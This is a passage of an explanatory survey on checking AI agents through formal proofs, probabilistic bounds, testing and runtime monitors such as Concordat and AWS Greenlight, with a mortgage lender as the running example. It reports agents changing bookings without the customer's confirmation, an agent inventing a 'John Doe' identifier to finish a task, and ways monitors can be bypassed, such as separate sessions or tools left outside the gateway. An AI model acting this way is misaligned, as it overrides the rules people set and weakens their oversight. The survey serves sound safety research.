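Every result so far depends on the ordinary software doing what the model describes. The freeze has to stop the figures from changing, and the shared balance has to subtract correctly. Even ZipperGen's Lean proofs cover only the definitions, which its Python code follows closely. Proofs about real code used to be too expensive for most organisations. The proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines.

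Agents also write code. If the lender's intake agent writes a short script to sort documents, a mistake in it could delete the passport copies that the lender must keep. *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of agents to write such programs with proofs of safety. People first write a small logical foundation for each field of work. Agents then add descriptions of what each available command does, based on the official documentation. The researchers audit a random 20% of these descriptions and test each collection of descriptions on three safe and three unsafe programs.

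After that, the descriptions are frozen, so an agent that fails to prove a program safe can't relax the definition of safety. Other agents translate the program into Dafny, attempt the proof and repair the code when it fails. Simple software checks reject proofs that assume what they should establish. Dafny's compiler then turns the verified version back into an ordinary program. The guarantee applies to this new program, and the original may behave differently.

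All 220 programs passed the verifier: 100 for graphics processors, 100 terminal scripts and 20 for robot arms. Wu and colleagues then ran independent safety tests on the finished programs:

| Programs | Verified | Passed independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Terminal scripts | 100 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Robot arms | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 18 failures mostly involved privileged access and programs running at the same time as others. The command descriptions omitted some of the commands' security effects, so the programs met the specification but were still unsafe. Of the three, terminal scripts are the closest to what a lender's agents might write, and nearly one in five verified scripts failed.

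A larger project covers software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). Such libraries matter to a lender because its intake agent opens files from strangers. If an image decoder had a memory error, an attacker could use a specially made payslip to take over the computer and bypass the ceiling check.

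The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications. According to the РБК-Украина news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for 239 entry points, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs, which are typically 600,000 lines long.

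The work also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and proved the repaired versions correct.

A typical proof shows that a particular test program, built from one of the 123 libraries, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is narrower than proving the library secure, and it doesn't show that the library's output is correct, so the library could still get a digit wrong when decoding a payslip. The test program runs one task at a time, has all its code in a single file, and runs on a RISC-V processor with a simulated version of Linux. Most company servers use other processors, so the lender would be running different machine code from what Claude verified. It would still benefit from the bug fixes if the libraries'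 maintainers adopt them.

Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups are building AI systems to verify software in hours or days, though people still have to supply the specifications.

As with CompCert, bugs turn up in code that the proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been proved correct in Lean. The test found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers often exploit, in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

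## What can be established about the language model itself?

The proofs so far assume that each language model may write anything. But a language model is also a program with a very regular structure. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Because these steps are arithmetic, it should be possible to prove things about them, as it already is for much smaller networks.

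### Bounding every output

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. The set is usually too large to test one input at a time. An example is the set of all images that can be made by changing each pixel of a photograph by a barely visible amount.

The commonest building block in these networks is the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the lender has a tiny network that scores how much an applicant's income has changed. The change x lies between −1 and 1:

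> score = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The lender wants a proof that the score never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU gives at most 1, but this only proves that the score is at most 2. The bound is loose because x and −x can't both be positive. The verifier therefore splits the inputs in two. If x is negative or zero, the first ReLU gives 0, and if x is positive, the second gives 0. The score is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property. Verifiers for real networks use cleverer bounds, but the leading ones follow the same method, called branch and bound.

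Splitting is expensive because each ReLU can be on or off, so 50 undecided ReLUs have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, like the satisfiability problem. A proposed combination is easy to check, because only linear inequalities remain once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. The problem is also at least as hard as satisfiability, because a network can encode a logical formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes:

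> ReLU(c − a − b)

This gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network that adds one such term per clause outputs 0 exactly when the whole formula is true, and a few extra ReLUs can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A method that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach 0 could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built in this way. The correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can expose verifiers that give wrong ones.

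### What the competitions handled

The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are some of the networks:

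| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set conditions over ranges of aircraft positions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

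The vision transformers are the closest to language models in design, and their creators gave them few layers because transformers are hard to verify. The largest network has 138 million parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter language model has about 500 times as many. Size isn't the only obstacle. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unfinished after 1,000 seconds each on six much smaller image classifiers that were trained to be robust.

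Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

The sentence classifier looks most relevant to a lender, because its training data include questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input. The verified region may leave out unanticipated paraphrases and include sentences with a different meaning.

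### Why "gives lawful advice" is a different kind of property

The lender would like a proof that its letter-writing agent gives only lawful advice. A verifier would need the possible questions expressed as ranges of numbers and lawfulness expressed as a condition on the network's outputs, and nobody knows how to express either in that form.

Whether advice is lawful also depends on more than its wording. "You needn't list the car loan" is harmless if the lender ignores loans that are about to end, but otherwise it may encourage a false declaration. The same sentence can also become unlawful when the law changes, without any change to the network.

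A language model cannot be guaranteed to obey even a simple ban on certain words unless the software that randomly picks each token excludes the unlikely ones. Without that exclusion, every token has some chance of appearing, so the model could write practically any sentence, and the lender can only ask how likely a given sentence is.

### Adding up the probabilities

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a program that answers this question for a given prompt, provided that another program can check each reply. Suppose the letter-writing agent has to complete "Your application has been" with one word, on a file that the lender has refused. The rule is that the word must not be "approved". One run of the model gives the probability of every word, and BEAVER checks the likeliest first:

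| Word checked | Probability | Complies? | Chance of a compliant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| declined | 0.90 | Yes | Between 0.90 and 1 |
| refused | 0.05 | Yes | Between 0.95 and 1 |
| approved | 0.04 | No | Between 0.95 and 0.96 |

The remaining 0.01 belongs to thousands of unlikely words that BEAVER has not checked. The true probability must lie between the bounds, because they are calculated from the model's own probabilities rather than estimated from a sample. For longer replies, BEAVER always extends the most likely unfinished reply, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches a given precision in fewer runs of the model.

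The experiments covered five models with public weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Some prompts contained instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the first task, replies must not contain any of 3,294 e-mail addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. In the second, code must not match a detector's rules for insecure programming. In the third, a classifier must not rate the reply as toxic. A prompt counts as safe if the probability of a compliant reply is at least 90%, as risky if it is lower, and as open if the bounds on that probability don't show which is the case.

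| Model | Secure code: safe / risky / open | Toxicity: safe / risky / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

BEAVER is more than good enough for a lender at showing that a prompt is risky, but it falls far short of what a lender needs for showing that one is safe. A prompt counts as "safe" here even if one reply in ten is bad, which would mean 1,000 bad letters a year for a lender that sends 10,000. Fewer prompts would count as safe under a stricter threshold. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 22 percentage points, so a typical result could not establish 99.9% compliance.

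The replies were also short, at most 16 tokens for e-mail addresses and 32 for the other tasks. A refusal letter has hundreds of tokens, and the number of likely versions grows with its length. The bounds hold only for the tested weights, prompts and way of choosing tokens. BEAVER also needs the model's full probabilities, which a lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't get, although the model's developer could run the check. BEAVER would suit an agent that answers only "clear" or "refer", since one run would then give nearly exact probabilities for the file being checked.

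If the agent writes out its reasoning before answering, the bounds apply only to the answer that follows that particular piece of reasoning. The answer may also depart from the reasoning. In cases where the code drafted in the reasoning had passed the security check, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky 22% of the time for one reasoning model and 49% for another.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search only for harmful replies, guided by differences in a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless replies. Each harmful reply found adds its probability to a lower bound on the rate of harmful replies, so poor guidance weakens the bound but never makes it wrong. For one prompt to a small model, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, which was compatible with a true rate between 0 and 5.2%. Using the guided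 search, they proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. This kind of bound can show that a model is not perfectly safe, but not that it is safe enough.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Testing works for replies of any length and for whole teams of agents, but its guarantees are statistical. Suppose the lender runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

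> (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The lender can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in at most about 0.1% of trials. (Nazeri and colleagues' formula splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, which gives 0.12%.) At 10,000 applications a year, a 0.1% failure rate would mean ten failures. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would require about 30,000 clean trials.

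Small error rates also accumulate over long tasks. If each step goes wrong with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of 1,000 steps without an error is:

> 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A mortgage application might take 20 steps. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, it has about a 98% chance of being completed without an error. Out of 10,000 applications a year, about 200 would still contain at least one error. For a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, the rate per step would have to fall to about 0.001%, and confirming that by testing would take around 300,000 trials without an error.

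### When trials aren't independent

These calculations assume that errors occur independently, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, one run in 1,000 could go wrong at every step while the other 99.9% have no errors, or every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error.

The lender can add up the error rates to get an upper limit on the chance of at least one error, whether or not the errors are independent. Over 20 steps, that limit is 20 × 0.1% = 2%.

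Assuming independence is more dangerous when one agent checks another. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of the passport numbers that must not leave the lender. If their misses are independent, both miss the same number only once in 10,000 cases. But if both run on the same language model, they may miss the same ones. The second detector would then add nothing, so the safe estimate of how often both miss a number is 1%. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, automate this reasoning for whole security policies. Their method calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the bound holds however the uncertain facts are correlated.

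The trials may not be independent either. If the lender tests 100 applications 30 times each, it has 3,000 results. But if an agent that misreads a payslip misreads it every time, the repeats add no information. The lender then effectively has 100 trials, and the upper bound is about 3%.

### When conditions change

The bound also holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones, and people have reasons to make them different. An applicant who is about to lose a house may plead, rephrase the request or try again with a debt left out. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the agent ignore a missing document. A random test of 3,000 wordings has a 97% chance of missing it. But a mortgage broker who discovers that wording can use it in every application, so the failure rate for that broker's applications could be far higher than the bound.

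Model updates break the assumption too, even when the model's name and version stay the same, as they did for Opus 4.6. Trials of the old model don't establish a bound for the new one. If the lender relied on live cases, it would need 75 working days at 40 applications a day to collect another 3,000, and the supplier might have updated the model again by then.

### Learning a model of the agent's behaviour

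Another approach is to record how an agent behaves and build a simple probabilistic model from the traces, usually a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Probabilistic model checking then calculates the chance of ever reaching a bad state.

Say that when a payslip is missing, the lender's agent asks for it 90% of the time and goes ahead without it 10% of the time. After a request, the payslip arrives in 80% of cases and is still missing in the rest. Going ahead without it leads to a breach 30% of the time. If b is the chance of an eventual breach while the payslip is missing:

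> b = 0.9 × 0.2 × b + 0.1 × 0.3, so b ≈ 0.037

The agent has a 96.3% chance of avoiding a breach. If it goes ahead without the payslip, the chance drops to 70%. A monitor that intervenes when the chance falls below 90% would step in at that point, before any breach.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, built a monitor of this kind. They tested it on a simulated household agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. A typical rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long with the stove on. When the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt:

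| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Wang and colleagues report that warnings cut a monitored agent's unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor, but this was fewer than half of its tasks. Dantas and colleagues include the 65.37% figure in their survey, which gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow areas.

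The threshold also determines the number of false alarms. In tests with a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3 but flagged every safe drive at 0.7. The lender doesn't need predictions for its debt ceiling, since ordinary code can block the approval.

### What the probability refers to

ProbGuard's probabilities describe the Markov chain, a much simplified model of the agent. People choose the chain's states by hand, and what happens next in the chain depends only on the current state. In the payslip example, an agent that has asked once is in the same state as one that has asked five times, although the second may be far more likely to give up asking and go ahead.

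Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough traces, the chain's prediction is probably close to the true value. To get within 10 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The experiments used 30 per task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Even with enough traces, it would cover errors from limited data but not errors from badly chosen states. With a 10-point margin, a predicted 95% chance of safety could mean a true chance of 85%, which is a large difference for a lender.

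The traces also come from running the agent without the monitor. They can help the lender decide when to intervene, but the chain doesn't predict how the agent behaves after a warning.

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes learning the formal model while the agent works, because a proof made beforehand may not hold in the real world. AgentGuard records each step and updates a Markov decision process, a version of the Markov chain that separates the agent's choices from chance events. A model checker then recalculates figures such as the highest possible probability of success and the lowest expected number of steps, and can alert a person if any of them crosses a limit.

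The highest probability of success assumes that the agent makes the best choice in every state, which it may not do. To assess safety, the lender should use the highest probability of a breach, which assumes the worst choices. If that probability is low, a breach is unlikely whatever the agent chooses, at least within the model.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani shows how to attach it to an agent that repairs software but doesn't measure any gain in safety, and developers still have to define the states by hand. Estimates learned during operation also take time to reflect a change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the lender has seen 20 breaches in 1,000 cases, and a model update then raises the true rate from 2% to 10%. After another 100 cases, ten of them breaches, the combined estimate is only 2.7%. Discarding the old cases after each update would avoid this, but the first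 estimates for each new model would then rest on very little data.

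## What do checks during a run guarantee, and what do they cost?

Statistical bounds and learned models give the lender an error rate, but they don't stop any particular error. A runtime monitor can stop one because it checks each action after the agent proposes it and before it is carried out. The monitor doesn't need to predict what the language model will write or know why the model wrote it.

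### From proposed action to verdict

Suppose the lender forbids sending a refusal before a human has reviewed the file. The letter-writing agent requests the tool that sends letters, with our applicant's file number and the text of a refusal. The monitor intercepts this request while it is still only text.

It then checks the request against the rules and the trace so far. It doesn't have to reread the whole trace each time. For this rule, it can store only whether each file has been reviewed, and update that record when the underwriter completes a review. Depending on the result, it allows the letter, blocks it, replaces it with another action (such as a request for a review), or escalates the case to a person.

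The monitor can only use what it can observe. If the underwriter reviews a printout and records nothing, the monitor will block a letter that complies with the rule.

### If the monitor can only halt

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can do nothing but halt a run can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. A breach of such a rule occurs at a definite point in the run, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Never send a refusal before human review" is a safety property, because the rule is broken as soon as an unreviewed refusal is sent.

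A monitor can base its decision only on the steps taken so far. If it halts after a given sequence of steps, it will halt every run that begins with that sequence, however the run would have continued. Halting is right only if all of those runs would break the rule. Every breach that the monitor prevents must therefore be certain after a finite number of steps, which defines a safety property.

"Every applicant eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, a rule that something good must happen at some point. Even after 400 days without an answer, one could still be sent the next day, so the monitor never detects a violation that justifies halting, and halting would guarantee that the applicant never gets an answer.

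A deadline turns this into a safety property, since seven days without a letter is a definite breach. But the monitor can't enforce the deadline by halting the run, because time would keep passing. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in 2005 that a monitor that can also insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The lender's monitor could insert an action that moves an unanswered file to the top of the underwriter's queue on day five, although the underwriter would still have to open it.

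### Where the check sits

In AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. At the lender, a call to the letter tool could trigger a rule that blocks the letter if it is a refusal and the file has no review. A rule like this applies only to the action the agent is proposing, whereas ProbGuard intervenes when it predicts a breach. The developer may still get the condition wrong.

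In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) try to catch such mistakes before the run. A language model turns a request in English into a policy, here a short program that accepts or rejects actions, and into a list of conditions the program must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities and tests the program. The verifier Nagini then tries to prove that whenever the program starts in a permitted state, its result meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work. During the run, the agent's actions only have to pass the finished program.

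Language models write both the program and the conditions, so the same misreading can end up in both. Another language model supplies the program's inputs during the run. A policy for the lender might need the income, the debts and whether the underwriter has signed. If the file contains a note that "the underwriter seems happy with this one", the model might record a signature, and the program would accept the approval even though the program's proof is correct. The lender could take these inputs directly from its database instead, but Miculicich and colleagues use a language model because much of an agent's data is unstructured.

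They also compare four responses to a violation. The system can end the whole task, block one action and let the rest of the plan continue, return nothing from the tool, or name the broken rule and ask the agent for a new plan. Letting the plan continue can cause further problems. For example, if the monitor blocks a payment, the agent may next send the client a letter saying that the money is on its way.

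Agent-C, also from 2025, uses an SMT solver to check tool calls against rules about the order of actions as the language model generates them. If a call would break a rule, the system makes the model generate a compliant one instead. The paper reports that this raised GPT-5's conformance with the formal rules from 83.7% to 100%. These figures don't measure conformance with the English rules behind the formal ones.

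### Taking the tool away

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) limits what the agent can request. A developer describes the work as a protocol, which is a set of states and the tools available in each. At every turn, the language model receives only the tools for the current state. The lender's letter-writing agent would not have the refusal tool until the underwriter had completed a review. If the model calls the tool anyway, the software rejects the call before it has any effect. A developer can also reserve a step for a person, so that the model can request the decision but not make it.

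Concordat rejects any protocol that has a state with no route to a final state. This helps ensure that every applicant eventually gets an answer, because there is always a permitted route to an outcome, though the agent may never take it.

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark where a language model plays a customer and the agent has the company's tools and a written policy. The policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes a booking. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to answer the agent's first request for confirmation with a reply such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

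| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Concordat's counts of zero unconfirmed changes follow from how it defines consent. It treats a customer's message as confirmation if it contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". The experiment used the same test to count unconfirmed changes, so "Yes, but not that one" would count as confirmation in both. The evidence that unconfirmed changes are a real problem comes from the standard agent's violations, many of which Sikaroudi checked by reading the messages.

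Neither difference in passed runs is statistically significant. But with Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer, and 128 runs are too few to rule out a real drop of several percentage points. The Concordat agent failed 13 runs that the standard agent passed. In 11 of them, it handed the customer over to human staff instead of getting a yes and making the change. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to its instructions, telling it to explain that it needed a clear yes and to ask again. With these instructions, the GPT-4.1 agent transferred fewer customers than the standard agent, but the change of model may also have contributed.

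When the customers were cooperative, neither agent broke the rule. A lender that tested its agents only on cooperative applicants could therefore conclude that an instruction in the prompt was enough to keep them to the rule.

The benchmark's score would not have corrected that impression. In the first Haiku run, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks but passed eight of them because the bookings ended up as the customers wanted.

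### When blocking helps the agent finish

A monitor can also increase the number of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used a later version of the airline benchmark, whose tools carry out any well-formed request even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures of an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool reported an error.

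The researchers added four fixed checks that run before the agent changes anything. One compares a proposed cancellation with the reservation record and blocks it if the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken make it ineligible. With these checks, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. For GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that experiment, and the margin of error around the gain extends almost to zero. A gain is plausible because a wrongful cancellation makes the task fail, while a blocked agent can still try something else.

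The cancellation check also helped when a customer lied to get an ineligible booking cancelled. Agents with the checks handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one. The check relies on the record, so a convincing lie doesn't affect it. This should appeal to a lender, provided the record is right.

Of the four checks, the cancellation check accounted for almost all of the gain, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Only 2 of the baggage check's 42 blocks were correct. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. This drop is within the margin of error, but much of it came from a bug that made one check reject requests the agent had already corrected.

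Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the airline's policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

Monitors can fail like any other software. An early version of Concordat accepted negative budgets, so an agent could increase its allowance by handing a negative amount to another agent. Reddy and colleagues' checks let an action through if they crash. That avoids false blocks in an experiment, but the lender should block or escalate any action that its monitor fails to evaluate.

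### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight, an AWS product in preview since December 2026, offers this kind of enforcement as a service. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a team first selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and checks for ways the agent could reach data or tools outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

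The approved rules run in a gateway or sandbox outside the agent, so the agent can't alter them. By default, it can't access any tool or network destination. Greenlight later proposes new rules based on the agent's recent activity, and the people who decide whether to approve them should read them carefully. If the lender's agents have been sending unreviewed refusals for a year, the logs will contain many of them, and a proposed rule may well permit them.

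LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company, wants to use Greenlight to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. Greenlight's support for multi-agent systems, which our lender would need, is still only planned.

Greenlight's rules are written in Dogwood, a language that AWS published in August 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar, an older AWS language whose rules judge each request separately, by letting a rule refer to earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a share sale only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. The lender's rule might be:

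> Permit a refusal letter if the underwriter completed a review of the same file within the past 24 hours.

In AWS's gateway, such a rule can cover at most 24 hours. If the underwriter reviews a file on Monday and the agent tries to send the letter on Wednesday, the gateway blocks the letter. For work that takes weeks, the lender would do better to record the review in the file and have the letter tool check for it there.

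The history also covers only one session, identified by a number that the calling software supplies. If the lender's two payment agents work in separate sessions, each session keeps its own total, so the client can again receive twice the daily limit. Changing a rule about past actions ends the open sessions, and new ones start with no history. This only causes delay under the review rule, since the gateway blocks a letter whose review it no longer has on record, but it is dangerous for a spending limit because the total goes back to zero.

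InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that a limit on total transfers can also fail when an agent makes several requests at once. Suppose the limit is 5,000 and the agent requests three transfers of 2,000 simultaneously. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. The two rules differ by a single word, and both work correctly if the agent makes its requests one at a time.

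In August, AWS's formal analysis tools could analyse plain Cedar rules but not rules about past actions. DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* reports that Greenlight now translates Dogwood rules into the proof assistant Lean and checks them there for conflicts, and that the check on each action adds only a few tens of milliseconds. In August, AWS still listed rules about what must eventually happen as future work. Schneider's result implies that enforcing them will take more than the power to block actions.

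### What AWS promises

AWS has made strong claims for Greenlight. ITWeb quotes its chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation" and that an agent cannot break a specified rule. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes the company's announcement as saying that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

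Another AWS representative, Bice, was more careful, telling the Czech magazine Computertrends that the proof covers only the rules and system a customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. It can reveal that the legal and finance departments want incompatible rules, but people have to resolve the conflict.

A lender should rely on Bice's account. A language model translates the English rules into Dogwood, and the proof doesn't cover that step. The claim that agents can't break a rule is also limited to actions that reach the checkpoint. AWS states that its gateway enforces rules on the tool traffic routed through it. If the lender leaves its e-mail tool outside the gateway, the agent can still send an unreviewed refusal.

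### Safe success and the verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues measure enforcement mainly by the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks correctly but breaks a rule in 30 of those 80, its safe success rate is 50%. They use this rate because the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many applicants got a proper decision.

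*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result on this measure. The study tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In one set-up, the model called tools directly. In the others, the same model also planned each step and then acted as a verifier, which could reject a proposed action and ask for a revision. One version of the verifier had the company's policy rules in its prompt, and the other had only general guidance. An automatic audit then checked the 2,970 runs for violations.

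The table compares direct tool calls with the verifier that had the policy rules:

| Model and tasks | Completed: direct / verified | Completed safely: direct / verified | Tokens used, compared with direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% | 2.2 times |
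| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 2.0 times |

At best, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of unsafe actions, with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings and peaked at 5.3% with the verifier but without the policy rules. In general, blocking an unsafe action does not give the agent a safe way to finish the task.

The safe success rate was between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier, and overall success hardly changed when Sah and colleagues added it, so these results do not show that the verifier made safe agents fail. Runs with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax, though it also includes tokens used by the extra planning step.

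The verifier intercepted 94% of unsafe actions, yet almost none of the completed tasks were safe, partly because a single missed violation makes the whole run unsafe. Over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures on retail tasks involved made-up identifiers, which are hard for a verifier that only reads text to recognise. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary software to reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session's records, but they did not test this.

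Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study. The experiments with Concordat and Reddy and colleagues' checks suggest the opposite. Both used fixed software instead of a language model as the verifier, and Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.2 are much more capable than the models in the verifier-tax study. If the confirmation rule were the only one, the Concordat agent's safe success rate with Haiku would be 82%. But Sah and colleagues audited several kinds of violation, and Reddy and colleagues measured only whether the agent completed the task, so the three sets of results can't be compared directly.

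The response an agent receives after a block probably matters too. Reddy and colleagues' checks returned a reason, which may account for part of the improvement. In one task, though, the agent kept triggering the same check and failed all five times. The lender's monitor could return a message that the file has no review, along with the tool for requesting one. If the agent proposes the same refusal again, the monitor should pass the file to the underwriter, who can review only 20 a day.

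## Can a counterfactual explanation show why the system decided as it did?

A monitor can stop a bad letter, but our applicant still won't know why the lender refused the loan or what to do about it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed answering such questions with a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The explanation consists of the values behind the result and other values that would have changed it, with everything else held constant. Because it doesn't describe the inside of the system, it is attractive for language models with billions of weights.

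### What would have met the ceiling?

For our applicant, the explanation module solves the lender's rule, 100 × D ≤ 43 × I, for one figure at a time or for both:

If only the debts change, they must fall by at least 150 (D ≤ 43 × 5,000 / 100 = 2,150). If only the income changes, it must rise by about 349 (I ≥ 100 × 2,300 / 43 ≈ 5,349). If both change, debts of 2,200 and an income of 5,117 are enough.

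Many other combinations would also work. Wachter and colleagues' ideal explanation describes the "closest possible world", the one with the smallest change, but they add that several varied explanations may help more. Which explanations help depends partly on what the person can change. The applicant can't sign their own exception, but their car loan ends after four more payments. That will cut their monthly debts by 300, twice as much as they need. The module can suggest waiting only if the file records when each debt ends.

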